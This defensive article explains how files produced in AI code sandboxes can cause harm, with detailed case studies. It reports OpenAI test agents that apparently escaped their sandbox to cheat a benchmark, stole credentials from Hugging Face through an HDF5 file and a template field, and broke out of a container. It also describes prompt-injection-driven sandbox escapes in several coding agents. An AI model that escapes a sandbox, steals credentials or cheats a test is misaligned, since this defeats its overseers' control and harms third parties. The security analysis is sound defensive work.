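# Checking files that come out of AI code sandboxes

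## How files leave a sandbox and why they need checking

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can write a program, run it and give the user the files it produces. Their operators run this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code can reach. The host is the machine or service outside the sandbox that starts the sandbox and receives its files. An output file is any file that code in the sandbox created or changed and something outside may read.

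People ask for charts, spreadsheets, web pages and whole software projects. Each of these ends up in a reading program, which is a program outside the sandbox that opens, converts, displays, scans or runs the file. A reading program has a parser, which turns the file's bytes into a structure the program can use, and parsers have bugs. Many formats also allow active content, which is any part of a file that makes the reading program act, such as a script, macro, formula or external reference. A file can therefore do damage after it leaves the sandbox, even if the sandbox worked as intended.

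### The route of one file

Suppose a user uploads a year of sales figures to ChatGPT and asks for a chart and a tidy spreadsheet. Sean Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* (2025), published by the security company Trend Micro, describes in detail what happens next. Park obtained the source code of the service that moves files in and out of ChatGPT's sandbox by having ChatGPT pack the code into an archive and offer it for download. He then deduced the rest of the design.

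In response to the upload, OpenAI's servers start a container, a Linux environment with its own processes, memory and file system. Inside it, a Jupyter kernel runs Python code and returns the results, and a small web service receives uploads, passes code to the kernel and sends files back out. The model writes Python code for the chart and the spreadsheet, and OpenAI's API server, which sits outside the container, sends that code to the web service. The kernel runs it and saves two files, say chart.png and sales.xlsx, in a folder called /mnt/data. The API server then fetches them by calling the web service's download function, which sends their bytes from the sandbox to the host.

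Park does not describe how OpenAI stores files after that, but the remaining steps are much the same in any such product. The host keeps a copy, and the user's browser displays the chart. A converter may turn the spreadsheet into a preview, and the user then downloads it and opens it in Excel. The next day, a colleague gives the spreadsheet to another model and asks for a summary. Four programs have now read the two files, and some of those programs are outside the sandbox operator's control.

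OpenAI has since extended the container. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) reported on 26 January 2026 that ChatGPT could run shell commands directly, as well as programs in ten more languages. It could also install packages from the public Python and JavaScript collections through a proxy (an intermediary server) run by OpenAI, and save files from the web into the container. The code still could not open its own network connections. Willison, a software developer, found no official documentation for these features, so he, like Park, relied on probing the system from outside. The route out appears unchanged, since Willison's examples still use /mnt/data. But a wider range of material can now end up in that folder, including other people's packages and files from other people's websites.

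### Where the sandbox's protection ends

A sandbox restricts code while it runs, for example by blocking attempts to read a forbidden file or contact a forbidden address. These restrictions do not apply when a file the code saved is opened outside the sandbox. Excel opens a saved spreadsheet with the user's permissions, and a converter on the host opens it with the host's permissions.

Sandboxes are still worth using. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* makes the case for them by describing an attack by the company's own security testers on PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. PandasAI filtered the generated code for dangerous operations, but the testers got around the filter by calling functions from unapproved libraries that the approved ones had imported. NVIDIA concluded that filtering is not enough on its own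 but isolation is, because it confines the damage to one session or one user. That conclusion is right for the code, but it doesn't cover a session meant to produce a file for use somewhere else.

Even an error that begins inside a sandbox can disrupt a program outside it. In June 2024 Park uploaded an Excel file with an ordinary-looking hyperlink in one cell, and the user saw a generic failure message. In his reconstruction, the kernel failed to parse the file, the web service passed on the raw error, and the API server could not handle the reply because it lacked the expected structure. This account is partly guesswork, and Park offers several possible causes for the first failure. Nobody lost data, and no code escaped the container. By December 2024 the same file produced a properly handled error, and Park's shorter article on the same research, *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part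 II*, describes the flaw as patched.

In the design Park describes, the service that hands over the files also runs inside the container. Only the administrator account can change the service's own folder, but Park lists the Python modules the service loads among the things an attacker in the sandbox could tamper with. He does not demonstrate such an attack. If he is right, the host should trust the service's report of a file's name, type or size no more than the file itself, and has to determine them independently.

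### Four ways a harmful file arises

A file can cause harm by mistake, without anyone intending it. The model may write code that saves a file of many gigabytes, or copies a customer's text into a spreadsheet cell where Excel treats it as a formula. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a guidance page from a nonprofit foundation for software security, gives the example of a program that builds file paths from a model's output. A badly formed path can lead outside the intended folder.

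In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in material a model reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The text can be in a web page or in a document that the user uploads in good faith. Park showed what could happen in ChatGPT's container if one such instruction made the model save a short script and leave it running in the background. The script monitored /mnt/data for Word and Excel files and replaced every hyperlink in them with an address of the attacker's choice (Park used a harmless test address). The user got back a document with the expected text and the wrong links. Since a session could last several hours, one instruction could affect every document the user uploaded during it, and people pass such documents on to colleagues. The demonstration does not measure how often ChatGPT would obey such an injected instruction, and it predates the container that Willison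 examined. But it needed no flaw in the container's isolation, because the script did only what code in that folder had permission to do.

A compromised software package can have the same effect without any change to the model's behaviour. Model-written code relies on packages maintained by third parties, and since the change Willison found, ChatGPT can download new ones during a conversation. A tampered spreadsheet library could add a link or a macro to every workbook it saves, and a user who read the model's script would find nothing wrong with it. OWASP also warns that models sometimes invent package names, which may lead developers to download malware.

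Lastly, a model may pursue its task by means that nobody authorised. Here the instructions are genuine and the code works as the model intended, but the model tries to get round a restriction. The main public case is the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, which the next section covers.

Separate defences against each of these causes are worth having, such as better training against mistakes, a detector for injected prompts, a list of approved packages and monitoring for misbehaviour, but none of them should decide whether a file gets checked. When a file arrives, the host usually cannot tell how it came to be as it is, and a macro that deletes documents does the same damage whether a confused model or a criminal wrote it. Detectors that look at the cause also miss things. Park notes that an attacker can reword or encode the background script each time, and NVIDIA's testers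 beat a filter that examined code before it ran. A check on the finished file has the advantage of examining what the reading program will receive.

Once a file fails its check, the cause matters. If a spreadsheet failed because of a mistake, the model can write it again, but if an injected prompt was the cause, every other file from that session is also suspect.

### What a reading program can be made to do

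How dangerous a file is depends largely on which program opens it. For example, a browser can run a line of JavaScript that a simple text editor would only display. The table lists the main kinds of programs that read files and what a harmful file can do in each.

| Reading program | What in the file affects it | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Scripts in a web page or an SVG image | The script runs, and may act on a site where the user has logged in |
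| Chat window that displays formatted text | The address of an external image | The program fetches the address and so sends out any private data an attacker has put in it |
| Office program | Links, formulas, macros | The user lands on a fake login page, a formula fetches outside data, or a macro runs code |
| Converter or preview service | Malformed structures, external references | The service crashes, reads files on the host or contacts internal systems |
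| Archive unpacker | Crafted file names, highly compressed data | Files land outside the intended folder, or the disk fills up |
| Terminal | Control codes hidden in text | Text disappears, a false prompt appears, or in some terminals code runs |
| Coding tool | Project settings and scripts | Commands run with the developer's rights |
| Another model | Text that reads as an instruction | The model obeys it and may write it into further files |

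Printing a text log in a terminal can be unsafe, because terminals treat certain character sequences as commands to move the cursor, clear the screen or change a colour. Most people would overlook this risk because a text log looks harmless. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that an attacker can use these sequences to fake prompts and, in some terminals, to execute code. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* (2024) adds that a model with code execution can produce them more easily and reliably, since a program can write any character. A simple remedy is to convert the control characters into visible symbols before printing the text.

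Coding tools raise a different problem, because running a project's files is part of their job. A later section deals with them.

### What OWASP asks for

OWASP calls this family of faults improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to another component without enough validation. On 3 August, OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its ranked list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) condenses the new edition's advice on improper output handling into one rule, which is to treat all model output as untrusted input to whatever system receives it next.

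The 2025 edition listed seven measures. Developers should treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to internal systems, following OWASP's general verification standard. They should encode output before returning it to users, so that browsers display code as text instead of running it, and the encoding should suit where the output will be used. Database queries should keep commands separate from values, and web pages should have a strict policy on which scripts may run. Developers should also log output and monitor it for anything unusual.

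The new edition also names terminals and code editors that act on control codes, and display programs that automatically fetch external resources, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Respan (2026) reports that it now includes insecure code from AI assistants as well. The entry still fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list. Invicti says this happened because the other risks became more urgent, not because this one shrank. The ranking gives three quarters of its weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to a record of public incidents, so it is weak evidence of how often harmful files turn up.

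In practice, the 2025 measures suit text better than files. Encoding a sentence before it enters a web page is routine, but no equivalent step makes a workbook or zip archive safe and leaves it usable. None of the seven measures mentions file types, unpacking limits or malware scans. Park comes closer with his advice to validate data entering and leaving the sandbox, and to confirm that outputs match the expected format before passing them on.

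### The cost of checking

The main objection to checking output files is that most of them are harmless. Scanning makes users wait, and some checks break good files. A filter that strips scripts from web pages also disables interactive charts that need those scripts, and one that removes macros ruins a workbook for a user who asked for the macros. Users who lose enough good files will look for a way around the checks.

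The objection is strong against running every check on every file, but much weaker against choosing checks to suit the program that will read the file. OWASP's advice to encode output according to its destination amounts to the same thing when applied to files. The chart from the example will appear in a browser as a picture, so the host can confirm that it is a picture of reasonable size and serve it only as one. It has no reason to look for macros. The spreadsheet will open in Excel, so the host should check its links, formulas and macros. If the user asked only for figures, the host can refuse macros outright because the user doesn't need them.

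Matching a check to the program that will read the file works less well when the host does not know which program that will be. The host knows how its own website will preview a spreadsheet, but a user who downloads it may open it in Excel, email it to a client or feed it to another model, and a check chosen for the preview covers none of those uses. For downloads, the host has to assume that the file will be opened in the ordinary programs for its format, with their ordinary settings. It also needs to be sure that it delivers the same file it checked, usually by comparing hashes, which are short values computed from a file's bytes.

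## A valid data file that revealed a server's secrets

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents ran in a sandbox, but they reached the internet through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. Several of them guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where people publish models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the test. Hugging Face described the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat, in a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

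The sandbox failed in this case, but the agents got into Hugging Face's servers through an uploaded file that anyone with an account could have uploaded. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, which gave the agents accounts to upload from. A company that previews files from its own sandbox faces the same problem.

### What an HDF5 file contains

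The file was in HDF5, a format that the nonprofit HDF Group maintains for storing large collections of numbers. Scientists use it for measurements, images and simulation results, and some machine learning programs store models in it. An HDF5 file holds named arrays, along with metadata that describes each array's dimensions, the type of its values, any compression, and where its raw bytes are.

Those bytes are normally in the same file, but a feature called external raw storage lets the metadata name other files instead. A laboratory can leave a huge instrument recording where it is and add a small HDF5 file that describes it, and analysis programs will read the two as one. According to the HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*, the feature dates from the format's first release in November 1998, and its designers intended it for trusted scientific work.

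When a program opens such an array, the HDF5 library opens the named files with that program's permissions. The library cannot check whether the bytes in those files are measurements. If the metadata describes an array of single-byte values, the library can load any file the program has permission to read, including a text file full of passwords.

### How the worker gave up its secrets

Hugging Face runs a service that opens datasets and shows their first rows, so visitors can see what a dataset contains before downloading it. The program that opens the datasets, called a worker, is the reading program here. An agent first tried to make the worker fetch data from an internal cloud address. According to the security company Elastic, this failed because the service accepted only web addresses on an approved list. The agent then switched to local files.

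On 11 July it published a dataset containing a valid HDF5 file whose metadata gave local paths as the location of the raw data. One of these was /proc/self/environ, a special Linux file that contains the environment variables of the process that opens it. Environment variables are named settings passed to a program when it starts, and operators often put passwords and access tokens in them. When the worker opened the path, it read its own variables. The service treated the bytes as array contents and returned them as dataset rows through its ordinary public interface.

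The agent used this method to obtain credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and to read the worker's source code. OpenAI found that agents in other test runs used it too, and shared a stolen credential on a message board they had improvised. One of them used it to get the keys to cloud storage.

At this stage the agents had not run any commands on Hugging Face's machines. The file would have passed a type check because it was a valid HDF5 file. A malware scanner that looks for known malicious code would have found none, since the harmful part was a file path in a field meant for file paths. A check for external storage could have caught it, but whoever wrote the check would have had to know that the feature exists and that this service didn't need it.

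### A configuration field that ran as code

Later the same day, the agents found a way to run commands. Some datasets come with a configuration file that lists where their pieces are stored. To avoid repeating long addresses, the list can use templates, which are text with placeholders. Hugging Face's worker filled in the placeholders with Jinja2, a common Python template engine that can also evaluate expressions. The worker did not use Jinja2's restricted mode, so an expression in an uploaded configuration could reach the rest of Python and, through it, the operating system.

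The agents did much more damage than the file read alone did. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 workers and installed a script that fetched new commands every five seconds. Less than 13 hours after running code in one worker, they had administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together). Hugging Face concluded from its reconstruction of the logs that the agents opened no customer content except five datasets apparently related to the test.

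The two flaws need different repairs. The HDF5 library worked as documented, and the mistake was letting an untrusted file choose which local files the worker would read. In the template case, the worker evaluated a field that should have held only data, and restricting file paths would not fix that. The worker should either insert named values into the text without evaluating anything or reject configurations that contain templates.

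Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described both routes as ways of running code. The company's later timeline corrected this, classing the HDF5 route as file disclosure. The correction matters to operators of similar services because blocking code in uploaded datasets doesn't prevent the file read if the service still follows external references.

### Who was responsible

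The HDF Group says the vulnerability was in the service. It calls the case a confused deputy problem, in which someone without access to a resource tricks a program that has access into using it on their behalf. The HDF5 library has no permissions of its own, so a new version would not have changed what the worker was allowed to read. The group objected when a presentation at the Black Hat security conference called the flaw an HDF5 vulnerability.

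Hugging Face also placed the fault in its own processing pipeline. It reported closing both routes, rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing credentials and tightening the rules for what may run on its clusters. Heber (2026), the HDF Group's executive director, adds that the repair changed how Hugging Face's software handles external references and involved no library update. Heber and Pourmal (2026), in *HDF5 Audit Report*, found too little public evidence to judge how thorough the repair was.

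The verdict is right about what had to be repaired, although the HDF Group has an interest in it. It explains less well why the mistake was so easy to make. Python developers had no simple switch for refusing external storage. Heber and Pourmal recount that the maintainers of h5py, a Python interface to HDF5, thought checking every array was possible but laborious, and asked the HDF5 developers for a central control. Proposals were under discussion in late August, but the audit lists none of them as delivered.

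Hugging Face was not the first to make this mistake. OSV's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that Keras, a library for building neural networks, had a flaw based on the same feature in February, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. When separate teams make the same mistake, the default behaviour is part of the cause. The HDF Group accepts some responsibility, writing that the feature working as designed does not remove it. The group plans a profile for untrusted files that would deny access to outside resources by default where appropriate.

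OpenAI describes another HDF5 technique, used on the same day, that made a worker read past the end of a block of memory and return some of the adjacent data. This doesn't fit the group's statement that the incident involved no memory-safety error in HDF5, though OpenAI does not specify whether the bug was in the HDF5 library or in code around it. Either way, a service that had only blocked external references would still have been vulnerable.

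### A worker with nothing to steal

The file read was serious because the program that parsed strangers' files also held the keys to production systems. Of their 14 findings, Heber and Pourmal rate only this combination critical. They advise anyone running an equivalent service to contain the problem within 24 hours of discovering it, and before the service processes another file.

The remedy is to split the work between two programs. A controller holds the credentials, fetches the uploaded file and starts a worker to parse it. The worker runs under an account with few rights and has no network connection and none of the controller's environment variables. It can read, but not change, its own program files and the uploaded file. It sends the rows back through a single channel in a simple format. The controller checks that the reply has the expected shape and size, stores the rows, and destroys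 the worker before the next file arrives.

Such a worker could still open the HDF5 file from 11 July. Linux would still provide /proc/self/environ, but the variables in it would be useless to an attacker. The worker's program files would also be readable, so they should contain only the parser and the service code it needs.

The sandbox needs to have no network access at all, including to internal services. OpenAI's agents had no direct route to the internet, but they reached it through a package service that did. A rented cloud machine adds another danger, because the provider may give temporary credentials to any program that can reach a particular internal address. The intruders collected credentials from Hugging Face's workers this way, so removing secrets from the environment variables would not have been enough by itself.

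The worker's isolation can also fail. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research environment used a published flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to escape a container and take over the host machine. Ordinary containers share their host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code escape. OpenAI afterwards required the workloads there to run in small virtual machines, which have their own kernels. These use more memory and take longer to start than a bare process. A service that handles many small files can keep a few ready in advance, as long as it uses each one once.

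Isolation doesn't make the worker's reply trustworthy. An attacker who controls the file can fill the rows with a script or instructions aimed at a model, so the website that displays the rows still has to treat them as untrusted text.

### Allowing only the features that are needed

The second part of the control is to refuse dangerous features before the library acts on them, which a service can do with a blocklist of forbidden features or an allowlist of permitted ones. The Keras flaw shows why an allowlist is safer.

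GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) explains how a malicious file of model weights could name a local file as the source of its numbers. Keras loaded that file's bytes into the model, and an attacker could recover them by running the model or obtaining a copy that the victim had saved again. Keras's safe mode covered only the reconstruction of Python objects and did not apply to weights. The developers blocked external references, but their fix missed virtual datasets, which are arrays assembled from pieces of other HDF5 files. The security company Rapid7 lists this gap as a separate vulnerability, fixed in versions 3.12.2 and 3.14.1. An allowlist that accepted only arrays stored inside the file would have excluded virtual datasets from the start, even if its author didn't know they existed.

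For a service that shows a few rows, the list can be short: arrays of numbers or text, stored in the file itself, with the library's built-in compression. This excludes external storage, virtual datasets, links to objects in other files, and plugins, which are extra code the library loads to handle unusual compression or storage. The library already has a setting that turns plugins off.

The check has to read the metadata without following any references in it, and has to apply to the same file that the worker later opens. Heber and Pourmal warn that an approval can become invalid if the file or a path changes between the check and its use. They would tie the approval to the open file and check again just before the library accesses anything outside it. If the check crashes or cannot finish, the service should withhold the file.

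An allowlist for HDF5 covers only what the HDF5 library interprets. Older Keras models in this format can contain Python code embedded in the model's description, and Keras versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 ran that code even in safe mode. The HDF5 library treats the description as ordinary data, so a program that loads models needs a second list of the kinds of model component it accepts.

Some people do need external references. A research group may keep its recordings in separate files on purpose, and a ban would make its data unreadable. The HDF Group is still collecting such cases, and its *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* includes an appeal to operators to describe which features they depend on. A service can support these users by letting them upload the extra files with the main one and allowing references only within that upload. It should reject absolute paths and paths that lead outside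 the folder, and log every reference it follows. Public preview pages rarely need to support external references, even with these limits.

### Each measure against the two flaws

The table shows how each measure, taken alone, would have affected the two flaws at Hugging Face.

| Measure | HDF5 file read | Template that ran as code |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials in the worker | The read works but yields no secrets from the environment | The code runs but finds no stored secrets |
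| Read-only view of one file | Protects other files, but not the environment variables | The code runs but cannot read or change other files |
| No network | No effect, because the rows return in the normal reply | The code cannot fetch tools, reach other machines or request cloud credentials |
| A new worker for each file | No effect | The intruder loses the worker once the file is done |
| Allowlist of features | Stops it | Stops it if the list also excludes templates |
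| No references outside the file | Stops it | Stops it only if the refusal comes before the worker evaluates the template |

The last entry depends on the order of operations. The configuration used templates to build the addresses of a dataset's pieces. If a worker fills in a template before checking whether the address is permitted, the attacker's code has already run by the time the worker rejects the address. The service would have to reject the configuration before filling in any templates.

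Only the two measures at the bottom of the table prevent either flaw outright, but the memory bug that OpenAI reported is a reason to keep the isolated worker even with a good allowlist. An allowlist covers features someone has thought about, but a permitted feature can still contain a bug. Heber and Pourmal found that the HDF5 library and its tools have repeatedly used sizes and positions from a file without validating them. If such a bug leaks a worker's memory, the damage depends on what was in that memory.

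### The same problem in other formats

XML, a text format used in SVG images and inside Word and Excel files, has a close equivalent called an external entity. An entity is a short name, defined in the document, that the parser replaces with longer text. An external entity takes that text from a file path or a web address. If a converter on the host expands external entities, an uploaded document can pull one of the server's files into the converted copy, just as the HDF5 file pulled environment variables into dataset rows. The usual fix is to turn off external entities or reject any document that defines entities. Many XML parsers now leave external entities off by default, but not all, so the operator has to check the parser in use.

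Linked images can instead send data out. Like the chat windows mentioned earlier, a program that opens a web page or Word document may fetch an image from an outside address and send private data with the request. The request also reveals that someone has opened the document. If a converter on the host makes the request, it comes from inside the operator's network and may reach internal services that outsiders cannot.

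Cutting off the converter's network access matters most for linked images, because the request for the image is itself the leak, and a converter without a network connection cannot send it. This measure would not have protected the stolen environment variables, which the service returned to the agent in its normal reply. Without network access, the converter produces a document that is missing the linked pictures. If users need them, a separate program can download them from approved addresses and put copies into the document before the converter opens it.

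## Files that coding agents leave for other programs to run

A preview service like Hugging Face's opens one file and returns a few rows, but a coding agent works in a whole project folder, called the workspace. The developer's editor, test tools and version control use that folder at the same time, so programs outside the sandbox can read a file as soon as the agent saves it, without anyone downloading it. Some of these programs also run the files they read.

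### A link out of the workspace

The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets shell commands write only inside the workspace, but the application itself runs outside the sandbox and also writes files. Before version 2.1.64, an attacker could use a sandboxed command and the application together to write files anywhere the developer could (CVE-2026-39861).

The attack relied on a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects programs to another path. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, sandboxed commands could create links to places outside the workspace. For example, a command could create a link called notes that points to the developer's home folder. If Claude Code later saved a file under notes, the path would look like part of the workspace, but the operating system would put the file in the home folder.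 Claude Code did not ask the developer to confirm such a write.

The attack needed both the sandboxed command and the application. The command could create the link, but the sandbox would have blocked it from writing through that link. The application had permission to write to the home folder, but without the link it would not have written there without the developer's approval. Writing to the home folder is dangerous because many shells run a startup file from it whenever a terminal opens, so an attacker who can change that file can run commands with all the developer's permissions.

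To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker needed a prompt injection that made Claude Code run the linking command. Anthropic sent out the fix through automatic updates.

### One flaw with two severity scores

Security teams often decide what to patch first by a flaw's CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10. Two versions of the scale are in use. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) gives the Claude Code flaw 10.0 under version 3.1 and 7.7 under version 4.0.

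Each score is calculated from a set of answers about the attack, and GCVE's *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP* (2026) lists both sets. In the version 3.1 answers, the attack needs no action by the user, and the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. In the version 4.0 answers, the attack depends on particular conditions, needs the user to be using the product normally, and harms no other system. Version 3.1 has no separate question about such conditions, and it records whether the user has to act but not how actively.

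A similar flaw in Cursor, a code editor built for working with AI, shows how much these answers affect the score. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) gives it 9.3 under version 4.0. The answers for the two flaws differ only in that Cursor's attack is scored as needing no particular conditions and no involvement by the user. Yet both attacks write through a symbolic link and start with a prompt injection. Most of the gap between 10.0 and 7.7 therefore comes from how the scorer treated the conditions for the attack, and only a small part from the change of scale. Prompt injection fits these questions badly because the user does nothing unusual but must still give the agent something to read.

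### Checking where a write will land

The obvious fix is to resolve links before writing. The program replaces each link in the path with its target, then refuses to write or asks for approval if the real location is outside the workspace.

Cursor already did this, but the flaw scored at 9.3 let an agent get around it. When Cursor could not resolve a path, it wrote to the original path anyway. An agent could cause the failure by linking to a file that did not exist yet, or by removing read permission from the path. It could then overwrite the helper program that ran Cursor's sandbox, so that later commands ran without a sandbox. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026), Cato AI Labs found this flaw and a related one, and Cursor fixed both in version 3.0, released on 2 April.

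The check should have failed closed by refusing to write. But refusing every path that doesn't exist would also block every new file. The program can instead resolve the folder, which should exist, and refuse to write if the final name is already a link.

Even after a path passes the check, it can change before the write. Between the time the program finds that the path is inside the workspace and the time it opens the file, a sandboxed command still running in the background can replace a folder on the path with a link. To prevent this, the program has to let the operating system check the path as part of opening the file. On Linux, the openat2 function can refuse all links or refuse any path that leaves a chosen folder. An older option refuses a link only in the last part of the path, so it still follows a linked folder higher up. For projects that use links between their own packages,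 requiring paths to stay inside a folder is more practical than banning links. Programs that unpack archives need the same protection, which a later section covers.

A simpler design is to have the application write project files from inside the sandbox. The operating system then applies the same limits to the application's writes as to the agent's commands, wherever a link points.

Anthropic has more than once fixed flaws in how Claude Code handles links. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which a link let the agent read a file that the user had explicitly put off limits. GitLab also lists a later flaw that combined links with Git settings and could overwrite a startup file in the home folder. If each feature opens files in its own way, each one needs the fix, so using a single function to open files throughout the application would leave fewer places to miss.

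### Pillar's seven findings

A file can be dangerous even in a place where the agent is allowed to write. On 20 July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published a series on ways out of the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises the seven findings. Two involve Git, which records a project's history, and one involves Docker, which runs programs in containers.

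| Finding | File or service involved | Host program that acted on it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity: macOS sandbox allowed too much | The macOS service that starts applications | The same service | Google called the report valid but lowered its severity |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI: access to Docker | Docker Desktop's control socket | Docker Desktop | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0, OpenAI called it informational, and the Gemini CLI team called it a documented risk |
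| Cursor: changed Python interpreter | An interpreter in the workspace | The editor's Python extension | Cursor fixed it in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor: Git settings under another name | Settings in a folder not called .git | The editor's Git extension | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI: Git command trusted by name | The settings file .git/config | Git, when the developer next compared changes | OpenAI fixed it in 0.95.0 and paid a reward |
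| Cursor: hook configuration | .claude/settings.local.json | Cursor's hook engine | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity: task that starts automatically | .vscode/tasks.json | The editor's task runner | Google called the report valid but lowered its severity |

Pillar's summary marks the Docker finding as fixed, and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* repeats this. But *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports a fix only from Cursor.

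### A changed Python interpreter

Python developers usually give each project a virtual environment, a folder with its own Python interpreter (the program that runs Python code) and packages. Cursor comes with an extension that looks for these environments when a workspace opens. The extension runs outside the sandbox and checks an interpreter's version by running the interpreter.

In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) had the agent replace the Python interpreter with a short script. When the extension checked the Python version, the script ran Lisichkin's commands and then started the real Python, which returned the expected output. The agent had only written files inside the workspace, and the developer had no reason to notice anything.

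The extension recognises a virtual environment by the files in it, whatever the folder's name, and searches two levels deep, so blocking writes to folders with the usual names would not have helped. Lisichkin got the same result with folders called data_cache and build_output. He proposes either turning off the automatic search or stopping the agent from creating or changing the files that make up an environment. The second option would be a serious inconvenience, because setting up a virtual environment is often the first thing a developer asks an agent to do. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) confirms the flaw and gives 3.1.2 as the fixed version, but does not describe how Cursor fixed it.

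### A hook that ran when the agent finished

A hook is a command that a program runs when a particular event occurs. Claude Code lets developers define hooks in a settings file, for example to tidy up the code each time the agent finishes its turn. Cursor supported the same file so that teams could use their existing hooks.

In *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026), the agent wrote such a settings file and a small script. When its turn ended, Cursor's hook engine read the file and ran the script outside the sandbox with the user's permissions. If the agent had tried to run the same command directly, the sandbox and the approval rules would have applied. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) adds that a malicious workspace could already contain such a file, so an attacker did not always need the agent to write one. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5.

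Cohen suggests asking the user before running a hook from the workspace, and showing the command and the file it came from. He thinks running hooks in the agent's sandbox would be even better. He attributes the mistake to the borrowed format, since developers can easily protect a product's own settings and overlook the ones it accepts from a competitor.

### Findings that are not about files

Docker Desktop runs a background service with broad access to the machine, and other programs control it through a socket, a local connection point. In the Docker finding, Lisichkin's agent asked this service to start a container with access to the user's home folder. The sandbox restricted the agent's own process but not the Docker service, which carried out the request. Checking every file in the workspace would not have stopped this, because the harmful step was a request to a running service, not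 an output file. The remedy is to block the agent's access to the socket.

In Cursor, this worked only if the user had turned on network access for the agent. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) adds that Docker Desktop and a related command-line tool had to be installed. OpenAI paid for the report but declined to request a CVE number, because Codex blocks such sockets unless the user's settings allow them.

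The macOS finding in Antigravity is mainly about the sandbox's rules, which allowed everything they did not explicitly forbid (Lisichkin, 2026, *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*). The agent did build a small application out of files, but the escape depended on an operation that nobody had thought to forbid and a system service that started the application outside the sandbox. The rules should have forbidden everything except what the agent needs.

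Codex ran certain commands, listed as harmless, without approval and outside the sandbox. One was `git show`, which normally displays an earlier change. In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) overwrote the project's Git settings by using an option that saves the command's output to a file. The new settings named a program for comparing versions, and Git ran it the next time the developer looked at changes. According to Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now also inspects the options and asks for approval unless the command only reads.

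### Why Google lowered the severity

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the developer or get them to trust a repository containing a hidden prompt injection. Google did not patch either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites another news site.

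Google's argument is stronger for the macOS finding, because that attack worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and let the agent run commands without asking. The task file bypassed Secure Mode. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) had the agent write a task that the editor runs when the project opens, and a setting that stops the editor from asking first. The task then ran once the developer restarted the editor and reopened the project, which most developers do anyway.

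The remaining condition is that the agent reads an attacker's text and obeys it. Coding agents routinely read unfamiliar repositories, so the first part is easy to meet, but the model may not obey. When Fogel reported the Codex flaw, the first reviewers could not reproduce it because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and OpenAI later confirmed a severity of 8.6. A company can use a model's refusal rate to estimate how often attacks will succeed, but the rate doesn't limit the damage when one does.

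Pillar predicts that thousands more such flaws will follow, but it has a commercial interest in a high estimate of the danger. It sells a product that records what an agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it, and whether code ran as a result. The individual findings are better supported, because Cursor and OpenAI confirmed and fixed most of the flaws reported in their products. Techzine notes that the security company Cymulate had described a similar method earlier in the year.

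Vendors still disagree about how serious such flaws are, and Cursor has been inconsistent. In August, Manifold Security described how a cloned repository could run commands outside the sandbox of Cursor's command-line agent before the developer had said whether they trusted the repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor changed this behaviour within three days but closed the report as having no security impact.

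### Protecting the files that start programs

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) lists three controls that the company's security testers consider mandatory. The sandbox should block network connections except to approved destinations, block writes outside the workspace, and block writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. These files include hooks, settings for connecting the agent to outside tools, and instruction files the agent reads when it starts.

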